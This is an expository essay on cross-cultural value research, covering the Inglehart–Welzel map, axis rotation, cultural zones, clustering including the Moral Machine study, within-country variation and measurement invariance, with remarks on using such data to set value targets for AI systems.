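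In his 2020 meta-analysis of cross-cultural studies, the Danish researcher Agner Fog left the axes where the extraction puts them. The strongest unrotated factor corresponds to Hanson's diagonal from lower left to upper right, and Fog interprets it as development or modernisation. The second corresponds to the map's vertical axis and reflects what is distinctive about East Asian cultures. Fog's factors come from a much wider set of variables than the Inglehart–Welzel map, so they needn't be at right angles on it. *Two-Dimensional Models of Cultural Differences* (Fog, 2023) analysed 92 variables from 33 studies in 125 countries and confirmed that two factors account for a large part of the variation.

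Hanson and Fog agree about the wealth axis and disagree about the other one. Fog's approach avoids a deliberate rotation, but I think its result still depends on the choice of questions. The first unrotated factor lies in the direction in which the variables vary together most, so adding a dozen questions on religion would change that direction.

Kaasa and Minkov (2022), in *Are Different Two-Dimensional Models of Culture Just a Matter of Different Rotations?*, tested how far rotation explains the differences between rival maps. Using WVS and EVS data, they replicated Inglehart's two dimensions even after taking account of criticisms of his choice of items. By rotating the axes, they could then align them with several other published models. They concluded that there is "no right or wrong placement of axes".

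Rival two-dimensional models are largely rotations of one another, but Schwartz's is a disputed case. Beugelsdijk and Welzel describe the dimensions behind Schwartz's values as the Inglehart–Welzel axes rotated by 45°. However, according to Minkov and Kaasa (2024), in *Aligning Schwartz's model of culture with that of Minkov-Hofstede*, Schwartz's model has no dimension for the contrast between East Asia on one side and Latin America and Africa on the other, a contrast the Inglehart–Welzel map does show. The two claims can't both be fully right, because rotating the axes of a plane never removes a contrast from it.

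Distances between countries are therefore much safer to use in a value target than scores on a named axis. An AI model rewarded for being close to Mexico gets the same reward however the axes are rotated, whereas a reward for "self-expression" depends on where someone placed that axis and what they called it.

### One dimension, two or three

Rotation requires a fixed number of dimensions, and researchers also disagree about that number. Beugelsdijk and Welzel report that the items behind the map yield two dimensions only if the analyst tells the software to extract exactly two. Otherwise they yield one, mostly because traditional values and survival values tend to occur in the same countries. Varimax can hide this overlap because it keeps the two axes uncorrelated. The criticism carries some weight because the map bears Welzel's name, but it is based on 20 items and may not apply unchanged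 to the standard ten.

Welzel had already revised the scheme in his 2013 book *Freedom Rising*. He replaced the two axes with "secular values" and "emancipative values", which he treats as closely related, and built each as an index of items grouped by theory. Emancipative values cover personal autonomy, freedom of choice in private life, gender equality and having a voice in public affairs. Abortion and homosexuality both belong to freedom of choice in this scheme, whereas on the older map abortion counts towards the vertical axis and homosexuality towards the horizontal one. The answer that abortion is never justifiable therefore counts as a sign of traditional values on the older map and of a lack of emancipative values in Welzel's scheme.

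Beugelsdijk and Welzel's three-factor analysis also depended on judgement. Its dimensions are collectivism–individualism, duty–joy and distrust–trust. The question about trusting most people loaded at 0.67 on the first factor and 0.49 on the third, but they assigned it to the third for conceptual reasons. They checked that this made no difference to their results on cultural change. They also dropped national pride, one of Inglehart's ten indicators, because it didn't fit any of the three dimensions.

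A single dimension would be a very simple target, but it would discard real differences. In the table above, Russia and Mexico have almost the same score on the diagonal from poor to rich, at −0.55 and −0.63. On the full map they are 3.5 apart, nearly as far as Russia is from the United States. Russians were far more secular and Mexicans far more self-expressive, and adding the two scores cancels out these differences.

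East Asia poses the opposite problem, since even two dimensions may be too few. Eduard Bomhoff and Mary Gu argued in 2012 that the index of self-expression values doesn't adequately reflect East Asian attitudes. For instance, people who press their demands in other ways score low on an index that counts signing petitions. Inglehart and Welzel's own figures are compatible with this criticism. When they predicted countries' positions from income, employment and years of communist rule, they had to move the Confucian countries up by 1.25 on the vertical axis and left by 0.49 on the horizontal one. The vertical correction was the largest for any of their nine cultural zones on either axis. This doesn't prove that the index mismeasures East Asians, who may simply hold unusual values, but a designer who wants to serve them should look at their answers to the separate questions.

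### Patterns between countries and patterns among people

Suppose a designer accepts the two dimensions and wants the system to apply them to individual users. If self-expression combines happiness, tolerance and trust, then perhaps a happy user is also likely to be tolerant. The map gives no grounds for this inference. In an invented example, the surveys ask 100 people in each of two countries whether they are happy and whether they accept homosexuality:

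| | Both | Only happy | Only accepting | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country C | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Country D | 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

In country C, 80% of people are happy and 80% are accepting. In country D, both figures are 20%. Happiness and acceptance are therefore perfectly correlated between the two countries. Within each country, however, happy people are less likely to be accepting than unhappy people. In C, 75% of happy people are accepting, compared with all of the unhappy ones. In D, none of the happy people are accepting, compared with 25% of the unhappy ones.

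In 1950, the statistician William Robinson showed that American states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy rates, although immigrants themselves were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than other people. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was high. Inferring individual patterns from group averages is called the ecological fallacy.

Inglehart and Welzel accept Robinson's point but deny that it discredits national averages. Economists use income per head without claiming that it describes anyone in particular. They are right, but averages that don't describe individuals have limited uses. In *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* (2024), Minkov, Vignoles, Welzel and colleagues treat comparing societies and comparing individual minds as separate traditions with different principles and goals. A target for a system that talks to individuals needs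 evidence from comparing individual minds.

It would matter less if people in the same country were nearly all alike, and Inglehart and Welzel argue that differences between countries are much larger than those within them. University-educated Americans are 2.5 times as far from university-educated Germans on the map as from other Americans, and almost four times as far from university-educated Japanese. Inglehart and Welzel also draw an oval to show the average standard deviation within a country, and it covers only a tiny fraction of the map.

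But the first comparison uses averages of large groups, which hide the variation within each group. The oval is also easy to misread. If people are spread around their country's position in a bell-shaped pattern on two independent axes, an oval that reaches one standard deviation in every direction contains only 39% of them. So even if nationality predicts someone's position better than any other single factor, it may still predict it poorly.

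### The case for the map

The best argument for the map is that repeated surveys produce the same two dimensions. Inglehart found them in data from 43 societies around 1990. They appeared again in the 1995–1998 surveys, which covered 23 more countries, and again around 2000. From one wave to the next, countries' scores correlate at 0.92 on the vertical axis and 0.95 on the horizontal axis, making them about as stable as income per head. Other survey programmes give similar results for related questions. For example, the share of people who never attend religious services correlates at 0.97 between the WVS/EVS and the European Social Survey across 22 societies.

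The horizontal axis also predicts things nobody asked respondents about. Across all available societies, self-expression values correlate at 0.81 with income per head and 0.85 with an index of effective democracy. Among countries that had been equally democratic in the mid-1980s, Inglehart and Welzel found that self-expression values in 1990 accounted for about half of the differences in how far the countries moved towards democracy afterwards. They say the paper doesn't set out to demonstrate causation.

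This evidence makes it very unlikely that the map is a statistical accident. National averages differ in a stable pattern that is related to how societies develop. But the evidence supports the plane more than the axes, because a stable plane would reappear in every survey wave however the axes were rotated, and whether they had Inglehart's names or Hanson's. The correlations are also weaker among more similar countries. The correlation between self-expression and income falls from 0.81 to 0.43 when only high-income societies are included.

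A country's position on the map can be predicted well from its wealth and history, which counts against using the map as a target. In their 2005 paper, Inglehart and Welzel built a model from income per head, the share of workers in industry or services, years of communist rule and an adjustment for each cultural zone. It explained 80% of the variance on the vertical axis and 84% on the horizontal one. For 12 societies that the surveys had never covered, it missed the true position by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.99 for guessing that each was an average country. This is an impressive result for modernisation theory, but it also means that designers can find a country's approximate position without asking its people anything about their values. Most of what they would learn from asking, beyond wealth and history, is in the remainders that the map leaves out.

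### Using the map to check a target

The map is more useful for checking a target than for supplying one. Suppose a team has collected detailed data on values from Sweden, the Netherlands, Canada, the United States and Britain. In the 1999–2001 figures, all five have self-expression scores of at least 1.37, while 33 of the 64 societies score below zero. The team can see from the map that it is missing more than half the range, which might not be obvious from a list of five countries on two continents.

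Predicted positions can help decide where to run the next survey. If the model places an unsurveyed country far from every country in the data, a survey there is probably more useful than another one in Scandinavia. The prediction shouldn't replace the survey, since the model was wrong by 0.92 on average for Sweden, a country that researchers had studied for decades.

A set of countries can cover the whole map without covering the full range of values. It might, for example, contain little disagreement about government surveillance, which isn't among the ten indicators. The team would need to check coverage question by question for the topics on which the system will have to act.

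Designers also can't determine from the map which values a system should favour. The World Values Survey calls movement towards the upper right an "emancipatory moral progression", and many people would agree. But "progression" is a moral judgement about the trend, and a Polish or Indian traditionalist could accept every coordinate on the map and still reject that judgement. Designers who want a system to favour self-expression have to argue for that on other grounds.

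## How countries are grouped into cultural zones

A calculation determines each country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, but not the coloured outlines around groups of countries. Each outline marks a cultural zone, such as Protestant Europe or Latin America. Designers with little or no data on a country might use the average of its zone instead, so it matters how people draw the boundaries.

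### Drawing the outlines by hand

The Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden, where the survey's secretary general works, describes the maps on its *World Values Survey* web page as "manually drawn and therefore approximate". Inglehart and Baker took their boundaries from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued in the 1990s that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilisations, by which he meant the broadest cultural groups with which people identify. They mentioned that they could have used a clustering algorithm, but they preferred to start from Huntington's theory and test whether his zones explained anything. They found that a country's religious or communist heritage still made a difference to its values after they accounted for economic development.

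It is reasonable to start from a theory and test it, but the outlines of the zones are then an assumption of the research rather than a result. A flexible enough line can enclose almost any set of neighbouring points on a chart.

In an interview with the Pew Research Center, Huntington spoke of "eight or nine major cultures", and he accepted that their boundaries shift as people redefine who they are. The mapmakers split his single Western civilisation into Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe and the English-speaking countries. They also put Japan, which he had treated as a separate civilisation, in a Confucian zone with China.

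Several zones are named after religions, which can mislead. Inglehart and Baker found that values differ much less between members of different religions in the same society than between societies. "Catholic Europe" therefore describes the history of certain countries and is a poor guide to the values of individual Catholics. A Catholic in Germany probably has more in common with her Protestant neighbours than with Catholics in Poland.

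### Countries that change zones

The World Values Survey has published a new edition of the map every few years, and the zones differ between editions. One older edition put Israel and Greece inside the outline of Catholic Europe, though in a different colour from the Catholic countries, and put Georgia and Armenia in the South Asian zone. *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map (2020)* puts Greece, Georgia and Armenia in Orthodox Europe.

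The set of zones also changes between versions. A version from 2017 gave the Baltic states their own zone and merged the African and Islamic zones, which earlier studies had kept separate. By 2020 the Baltic label had disappeared, and "South Asia" had become "West & South Asia". The merged African-Islamic zone contains Yemen and Saudi Arabia but also Zambia and Rwanda, where most people are Christian. The 2020 version prints the names of Muslim countries in italics because some of them are in other zones.

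Some redrawing of the zones is legitimate, since countries' positions change from one survey wave to the next. But the mapmakers can also rename or merge zones even if no one in Estonia or Zambia has changed their answers.

Other researchers have grouped countries using different data. The GLOBE team, which surveyed middle managers, proposed ten clusters based on history and earlier studies, then checked statistically whether the managers' answers fitted them. In 1985, Simcha Ronen and Oded Shenkar reviewed eight studies of employees' attitudes and grouped countries that the studies repeatedly placed together. This produced eight clusters and left four countries ungrouped. Their 2013 update has eleven clusters.

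| Country | Older edition of the map | GLOBE | Ronen and Shenkar, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Inside the outline of Catholic Europe | Latin Europe | No cluster |
| Greece | Inside the outline of Catholic Europe | Eastern Europe | Near Eastern, with Turkey and Iran |
| Georgia | South Asia | Eastern Europe | Not covered |
| Japan | Confucian | Confucian Asia | No cluster |
| India | South Asia | Southern Asia | No cluster |

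The three schemes agree about many countries. All of them group Sweden with Denmark, Australia with Canada, and Colombia with Venezuela, even though they use different questions and kinds of respondents, so the cores of the zones are probably real. They disagree about countries at the edges, where using an average from the wrong zone would do the most damage.

A cultural zone can have several plausible borders even when its core members are undisputed. Inglehart and Carballo (2008) concluded in *¿Existe Latinoamérica?* that Latin America is a coherent cultural region, but they acknowledged two rival ways to draw its border. If the shared heritage is Hispanic, the zone includes Spain and Portugal. If it is Catholicism, the zone includes all historically Catholic societies, so Poland and the Philippines would also belong.

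### Letting an algorithm draw them

Clustering algorithms group countries by a fixed rule, so analysts don't have to place Israel or Greece individually. The most common one is k-means. The analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*, and the algorithm picks *k* starting centres. It assigns every country to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its countries, and repeats both steps until no country changes group. Since the result can depend on the starting centres, analysts run the algorithm many times and keep the grouping with the smallest sum of squared distances between countries and their centres.

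The six countries whose positions have already come up show how this works. With self-expression first and secular-rational values second, Inglehart and Welzel place Sweden at (2.22, 1.60), the United States at (1.64, −0.53), Mexico at (0.58, −1.47), India at (−0.50, −0.53), Poland at (−0.56, −0.44) and Russia at (−1.86, 1.08). The best k-means groupings are:

| Number of groups | Vertical axis | Groups |
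|---|---|---|
| 3 | As published | Sweden / United States, Mexico / India, Poland, Russia |
| 3 | 10% shorter | Sweden, United States / Mexico, India, Poland / Russia |
| 3 | 10% longer | Sweden / United States, Mexico, India, Poland / Russia |
| 2 | As published | Sweden, United States / Mexico, India, Poland, Russia |
| 4 | As published | Sweden / United States, Mexico / India, Poland / Russia |

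Mexico is 1.42 from the United States and 1.43 from India, so small changes are enough to move it to another group. On the published axes, the three ways to form three groups have nearly equal total squared distances of 3.82, 3.91 and 3.96. The algorithm reports only the grouping with the smallest total, so a designer who looked only at that result would not know that Mexico was a borderline case.

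There is no correct length for the vertical axis. The published scores give both axes the same spread, so a typical difference in secular values counts as much as a typical difference in self-expression. Someone building an AI tutor for religious schools might reasonably want to stretch the vertical axis by much more than 10%.

Hierarchical clustering doesn't require the analyst to choose the number of groups in advance. Every country begins as its own group, and the algorithm merges two groups at a time until only one is left. The result is a tree, which the analyst can cut at any level. Ward's method, a common version, always makes the merger that adds least to the total squared distance within groups. For the six countries, it first joins India with Poland, then the United States with Mexico, then Russia with India and Poland. This leaves the same three groups that k-means finds on the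 published axes. The next merger adds Sweden to the United States and Mexico, so with two groups, Ward's method puts Mexico with Sweden, while k-means puts it with Russia. Ward's method can't undo its earlier merger of Mexico with the United States, whereas k-means starts afresh for each number of groups.

An example with only six countries makes the problem look worse than it usually is. In the full data, the Nordic countries would be grouped together under almost any setting. The example also shows that an algorithm does not correct for what the map leaves out. It groups India and Poland together in every row of the table because their coordinates are almost identical. The people who drew the zones by hand separated them, probably correctly.

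### Three clusters from the Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine Experiment*, published in *Nature* in 2018 by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, is the best-known use of clustering on moral data. It collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to its website chose which of two groups of characters a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. The groups varied in nine factors, including age, sex, number and social status.

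The researchers calculated how strongly each factor affected people's choices in every country with at least 100 respondents, which left 130. They rescaled the nine results so that each had the same spread across countries, and applied Ward's method. This produced three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many Protestant, Catholic and Orthodox countries in Europe.
- The Eastern cluster contains Confucian countries such as Japan and Taiwan, together with Islamic ones such as Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
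- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories that France once ruled.

Awad and colleagues describe the clusters as broadly consistent with the Inglehart–Welzel map. Some of the smaller branches of the tree do match the map, such as the one that joins Scandinavia with other Protestant countries and the one that joins the English-speaking countries. The Eastern cluster matches much less well, because it includes both Confucian countries, which are near the top of the map, and Islamic countries, which are near the bottom. These two groups evidently differ greatly over religion but agree more about whom a car should spare.

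Some placements are also surprising. KQED's *Should Self-Driving Cars Have Ethics?* lists Hungary and the Czech Republic in the Southern cluster, and Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* puts Kenya and South Africa in the Western one. The link to France may reflect a real cultural similarity, since Bonikowski's *Cross-national interaction and cultural similarity* found, using WVS data on 19 populations, that those once part of the same empire tended to be culturally similar.

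Chance probably explains some of the other cases. The smallest national sample had 101 people. If each completed one session, they made about 200 decisions in dilemmas about age. The preference for sparing the young, measured as the difference between the probabilities of sparing young and old characters, would then have a margin of error of about ±0.12. Most of the countries the paper plots lie between roughly 0.4 and 0.6, so random error could easily move a country with a small sample across much of that range.

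The sample is another reason for caution, because people chose to visit the website. Awad and colleagues say policymakers shouldn't treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer, and describe their visitors as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy population. Internet-connected, tech-savvy Kenyans may well resemble Americans more than other Kenyans do. Language doesn't seem to produce the three clusters, though, since the same ones appeared when the researchers used only participants who had relied on the pictures and never opened the written descriptions.

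The cluster profiles are also easy to misread because they show how far each cluster is from the average country. The Eastern cluster's preference for sparing the young is weak compared with that average, but people in Eastern countries still clearly preferred to spare the young. A car company that programmed its vehicles in Japan to ignore age because of the cluster profile would be going against what Japanese visitors chose.

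### How much of the variation lies between countries

Every method so far has grouped whole countries. Whether that is sensible depends partly on how much people in the same country differ.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared value priorities across countries in three data sets: 41,968 students and teachers from 67 countries, representative samples totaling 42,359 people from 19 European countries, and 84,887 WVS respondents from 62 countries. Each data set measures values differently, and they found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Schwartz (2014), in *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture*, summed up the work as showing that values vary much more within countries than between them. He concluded that a society's culture can't consist of values all its members hold. He now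 thinks of it as an underlying system of norms that justifies how the society works, whether or not a given individual shares them.

In a 2016 meta-analysis of 558 studies that had used Hofstede's dimensions, Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman found that about 80% of the variation was within countries and about 20% was between them. They suggested that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions, or of rich and poor, than of countries.

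When 80% of the variance in scores on a cultural dimension is within countries, nationality is a weak predictor of one person's score. If an AI system guesses a user's score from her country's average instead of the world average, its typical error shrinks by only about 11%, since √0.8 is about 0.89.

However, the 80% includes random error as well as real differences between people. Many survey answers are unstable. If half of the variation within countries were noise, differences between countries would make up 0.2/0.6, or 33%, of the real variation instead of 20%, and most of it would still be within countries.

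Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues measured the distance between countries in a way that takes differences within them into account. They adapted an index from population genetics to WVS answers. For one question, the calculation is:

Distance = (H_total − H_within) / H_total

H_total is the probability that two people drawn at random from both countries combined give different answers. H_within is the same probability for two people from the same country, averaged over the two countries. If 80% of people in one country say yes and 40% in the other, H_total is 0.48 and H_within is 0.40, so the distance is 0.17. Even with a gap of 40 percentage points, then, 83% of the disagreement is within the two countries. Averaging over many questions gives an overall distance from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (no overlap).

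Awad and colleagues plot 72 countries by their distance from the United States on this measure, and all the distances are below about 0.25. Countries with larger distances also tended to differ more from the United States on the Moral Machine, with a correlation of 0.49. This is decent evidence that WVS answers are related to moral choices that the survey didn't cover, although there are plenty of exceptions.

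The measure has two advantages over zones for specifying a value target. It uses the full distribution of answers, so it distinguishes countries that have the same average but different amounts of internal disagreement. It also gives a distance between every pair of countries, so it needs no boundaries. Researchers can apply it to regions, religions or age groups as easily as to countries.

### The case for nations

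Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On "Nationology"*, defend nations as units of culture. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so pointing to differences between individuals misses the subject. They also rely on averaging to remove noise and personal quirks. The paper compares a nation to a gravitational field. Other influences also pull on people, but subcultures stay within a limited orbit around the national centre. In WVS data, respondents' values form concentric circles around their nation's average position, dense in the middle and thinner further out. (Welzel is a vice-president of the association that runs the WVS, and his own map has nations as its units.)

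The circles are weaker evidence than they look, because almost any large group whose members vary in many independent ways will be densest near its own average. Dentists would form such circles too, as would people born in March. On a divisive question, there may be hardly anyone at the centre.

A 2012 study by Michael Minkov and Geert Hofstede gives better evidence that nations are meaningful cultural units. They clustered 299 regions inside 28 countries by their WVS answers, without giving the algorithm each region's country. The regions overwhelmingly formed national groups, and mixing across borders was rare, even between countries with much shared history. Arbitrary groups, such as people born in March, would not cluster together like this. Inglehart and Baker's finding about religion also supports grouping people by nation, because it implies that nationality is a better guide to someone's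 values than religious affiliation.

Regions of the same country also share a survey team and usually a translation. If a translator picks a harsh word for "obedience", people in every region of that country will appear to value it less. Shared survey teams and translations may explain some of the national pattern in Minkov and Hofstede's clusters, though they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

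The two sides are largely answering different questions. Taras and colleagues found that a person's country is a poor predictor of their individual score, while Minkov and Hofstede found that averages from the same country resemble each other. Both can be true, which is also why Agarwal and colleagues could identify people's countries from their combined answers.

National averages can also hide differences between large groups. GLOBE's researchers treated white and black South African managers as separate samples, and put the white sample in the Anglo cluster and the black sample in the sub-Saharan Africa cluster. A single South African average would have put both groups somewhere between the two clusters. The researchers also divided Switzerland by language, with French speakers in Latin Europe and German speakers in Germanic Europe.

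### The charge of essentialism

Fred Dervin, Robyn Moloney and Ashley Simpson made a more fundamental criticism in 2020. They argued that the Inglehart–Welzel map is potentially racist and culturally essentialist, meaning that it treats the members of a culture as if they shared a fixed inner nature. In their view, the map's generalisations stigmatise developing countries and label them as inferior to countries that are mostly white, European and Christian.

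The argument made by Akaliyski and colleagues suggests a reply to the first half of Dervin's charge, though they don't address Dervin by name. A national average, like income per head, describes a population and doesn't imply that every Nigerian thinks alike. The map also doesn't treat cultures as fixed, since the researchers who made it have spent decades documenting how values change with economic development.

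This reply works for the map as social science, but not for an AI system that learns a user is Nigerian and assumes she holds Nigeria's average values. Such a system would be essentialist in the sense Dervin and his co-authors object to, and it would often be wrong, because people differ so much within countries. A more defensible system would use the national figures only as a starting point and drop them quickly once the user said something about her own views.

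The complaint about ranking is harder to dismiss, since the World Values Survey itself describes movement towards the upper right of the map as moral progress. A designer can use the data without that commentary, but readers may still take labels such as "survival values" as a judgement.

### Whose average stands for whom

Zones affect a value target when designers use them to pool countries or fill gaps in the data. Inglehart and Carballo report that the share of people who call religion very important in their lives was 53% in the United States, 16% in Britain, 53% in Poland and 34% in Italy. The 2020 map puts the United States and Britain in the English-speaking zone, and Poland and Italy in Catholic Europe. If a company trained one assistant for the United States and Britain and weighted them equally, its target would be 34.5%. That is close to Italy's figure, but 18.5 points too high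 for Britain and 18.5 points too low for the United States. On this question, the United States matches Poland, which is in another zone.

All four countries have survey data, so the company can use each country's own answers and doesn't need zones. How much weight each country should get in a pooled target is a separate problem.

Countries that the surveys have never reached are harder to handle, because somebody has to decide which other countries can stand in for them. In Inglehart and Welzel's model for predicting the positions of unsurveyed societies, the vertical adjustment for the Confucian zone is nearly a third of the map's height. Whether to call an unsurveyed country Confucian is partly a historian's judgement, but it could change the country's estimated values more than a large difference in income would.

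Designers can test whether a cultural zone is a good basis for estimating an unsurveyed country's answers by hiding one surveyed country at a time. They would estimate the hidden country's answers from the rest of its zone, from countries with similar incomes, and from the average of all other countries, then compare each estimate with the real answers. If the zone gives the best estimates for questions about family but not for questions about surveillance, they should use it only for the family questions. For borderline countries such as Israel, they can try every zone that researchers have proposed. If the estimates differ widely, they should leave the question open until someone runs a survey there.

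Designers can do the same check within a country. If the sample includes enough members of a minority, they can compare the minority's answers with the national average before using that average to represent it. National samples are usually too small to do this for small minorities, and grouping countries differently can't make up for that.

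## Whether answers mean the same in different countries

When designers rank countries, pool them or estimate one country from its neighbours, they assume that a 7 on the abortion scale reflects the same view in Seoul as in Lagos. This assumption, called measurement invariance, holds if a question relates to the underlying value in the same way in every group compared.

### What has to match

A simple model describes how a value becomes an answer:

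answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error

The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose underlying value is zero, which usually means average. The loading is how many scale points the answer rises when the value rises by one unit. The error is the part of the answer peculiar to that person on that day. If intercepts and loadings are the same in every country, then apart from sampling error, countries' average answers differ only because their values differ. A learning system could then use one version of P(answer | U) for everyone.

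Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, distinguishes three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What must match between countries | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions load on the value | Whether the questions measure a recognisably similar value |
| Metric | Also the size of the loadings | How the value varies within each country, and how it relates to age or income |
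| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The countries' averages |

Suppose people in countries A and B have the same average tolerance of abortion, 0.4 units above zero. The loading is 1.5 in both countries, but the intercept is 5 in A and 4 in B. The average answer is then 5 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 5.6 in A and 4.6 in B. An analyst who assumes equal intercepts will wrongly conclude that A is more permissive by 1/1.5, or 0.67 units. If a designer counts an average answer above the scale's midpoint of 5.5 as acceptance, an assistant will treat abortion as accepted in A and rejected in B.

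Comparisons within each country still work, because someone who is one unit more tolerant than her neighbour will answer 1.5 points higher in either country. Metric invariance is therefore enough for studying what correlates with a value, but not for ranking countries on it.

Nobody can detect the false gap from this one question, because the same averages would appear if people in B really were less tolerant. With several questions, researchers can sometimes find the problem. Take three countries' invented averages on a ten-point scale:

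| Country | Divorce | Abortion | Homosexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Country C matches country A on two questions but not the third, so the difference must come from something specific to that question, either its wording or a distinct view of homosexuality. Country D scores one point lower than A on all three. Its people may be less permissive, or they may just favour low numbers, and if the three loadings are equal, no invariance test can distinguish these explanations. Many of the best-known WVS questions, such as those on trust and the importance of God, are single items, so researchers have to assume invariance without testing it.

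### Why the scale shifts

A mistranslated question can shift a country's answers, and so can a correct translation that brings different cases to mind in different countries. Where abortion is legal only to save the woman's life, people asked whether abortion is ever justifiable may picture that situation, while people elsewhere may picture an unplanned pregnancy at 19.

People also judge themselves against those around them. Someone who goes to church monthly might call religion "rather important" in a devout town and "very important" in a secular city. These comparisons make countries look more alike than they are.

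Another source of error is that some people tend to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out. This can distort answers to three WVS questions on gender equality, which present statements such as "men make better political leaders than women" and count disagreement as support for equality. Suppose 70% of people in two countries would reject that statement on reflection. In one country nobody agrees out of habit, and in the other 30% do, whatever their views. The survey will show 70% rejecting the statement in the first country and 49% in the second. If half the sample in the second country heard the opposite statement, 79% of that half would agree with it. The 30-point gap between the 79% who agree with the opposite statement and the 49% who reject the original would reveal the habit.

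Some people prefer the ends of a scale. Sokolov imagines two countries with equally favourable views on a four-point question, where a fair average would be about 3.5. If people in one country choose extremes and people in the other avoid them, the averages will be close to 4 and 3, a gap of a third of the scale's range even though their views are equally favourable. He adds that measured differences in response habits between countries are often not large, so this example is closer to a worst case.

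### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary people, whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Suppose an interviewer describes Rosa, who prays only on major holidays, and Tomas, who prays daily and consults a cleric before any big decision. Two respondents then rate the importance of religion from 1 to 10:

| Respondent | Rosa | Tomas | Herself or himself |
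|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, in a devout town | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Jon, in a secular city | 5 | 9 | 7 |

Jon rates himself two points higher than Ines rates herself, but both place themselves between Rosa and Tomas. Researchers can use that relative position instead of the raw number, which removes the difference in how Jon and Ines use the scale.

The political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004 with a question about how much say people have in government. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexicans did, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party and China had no competitive national elections. After the correction, Mexicans ranked higher than Chinese respondents.

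The method assumes that respondents apply the same standard to themselves as to the people in the vignettes, and that everyone understands each vignette in the same way. The second assumption is hard to meet for values, since "prays daily" may suggest unusual piety in one country and ordinary manners in another. Vignettes also take up interview time, and they can't correct answers from past surveys that didn't include them. They are most practical for a few questions that a system's behaviour will depend on.

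### Tests on the WVS indices

In 2016, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods used WVS data from 1981 to 2014 to test both axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map and Welzel's later indices of secular and emancipative values. According to Sokolov, they concluded that the scores were mostly not comparable between countries, apart from a few rich Western ones. But their test of emancipative values covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them represented by a single country each, and eleven of the index's twelve questions.

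Sokolov tested the full index in all ten zones. It has four components with three questions each:

- Autonomy: whether children should learn independence and imagination, and whether obedience is missing from the respondent's list.
- Choice: how justifiable divorce, abortion and homosexuality are.
- Equality: whether men should have priority for jobs, leadership and education.
- Voice: how much priority people give to free speech, a say in government, and a say at work and in their communities.

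Sokolov first fitted one model to data from 306,406 people in 99 countries. It scored 0.905 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is a common benchmark. He judged the model misspecified, though not clearly unacceptable. He then fitted it to each zone separately, using data from 2010–2014. In every zone, at least one question had a loading below 0.30, a lenient minimum. In five zones, he had to drop the free speech question to get a solution.

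The components also related differently to the overall index. Protestant Western Europe is Welzel's "Reformed West", and his "Indic East" includes Pakistan and Bangladesh:

| Component | Protestant Western Europe | Sinic East | Indic East | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.71 | 0.58 | Not significant | 0.53 |
| Choice | 0.61 | 0.61 | Not significant | 0.66 |
| Equality | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
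| Voice | 0.27 | 0.56 | No estimate | 0.23 |

In Protestant Western Europe, people who support gender equality tend to score higher on the rest of the index, but in sub-Saharan Africa and the Indic East, support for equality barely predicts the other answers. The index therefore fails even the lowest standard in the table of levels. The four components are more evenly correlated in the Sinic East than in Protestant Western Europe, so the failure doesn't simply separate the West from everyone else.

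Question format explains some of the failure. Free speech and a say in government are on the same list of national aims, so a respondent who picks one has less room for the other, and ordinary factor analysis handles such lists badly. But the equality questions also failed, and they use normal agree–disagree scales.

### Settling for approximate invariance

Only the choice component had high loadings in every zone, but it still failed the strict tests. Researchers often treat a drop of more than 0.01 in the fit index as failure. Requiring equal loadings across the ten zones reduced the index from 1.000 to 0.911, and also requiring equal intercepts reduced it to 0.557.

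Demanding exact equality across dozens of countries may be unreasonable, however. One compromise, partial invariance, requires only some of the questions to work the same way in every country. Another, the Bayesian approximate method, allows each country's loadings and intercepts to deviate slightly from the average. The analyst sets the variance of these deviations. With a variance of 0.01, 95% of the values should be within about 0.2 of the average, and with 0.05, within about 0.44.

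When Sokolov compared zones using divorce as the reference question, choice passed at 0.01. With homosexuality as the reference, it passed only at 0.05. When he compared countries, again at 0.05, choice passed in four of six waves, was borderline in the sixth and failed in the fourth. Removing Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia made the fit acceptable in the fourth wave, and removing Bahrain, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco, Pakistan and Palestine improved it considerably in the sixth.

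In several of these Muslim-majority countries, views on homosexuality were only weakly related to views on abortion and divorce. In the fourth wave, the loading for homosexuality averaged 0.63 across countries but was 0.01 in Pakistan. Sokolov attributes the difference mainly to religious law, which permits abortion and divorce in some circumstances but treats homosexual acts as a crime. If he is right, the failed test reflects a real difference in people's values, and a designer should keep the three answers separate for Pakistan.

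Sokolov concluded that choice is comparable between countries, but later evidence has weakened the case for this. His stricter checks of choice held at a variance of 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the wave. In *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* (2021), he reports newer simulations suggesting that a variance of 0.005 to 0.01 may be necessary to rank countries accurately.

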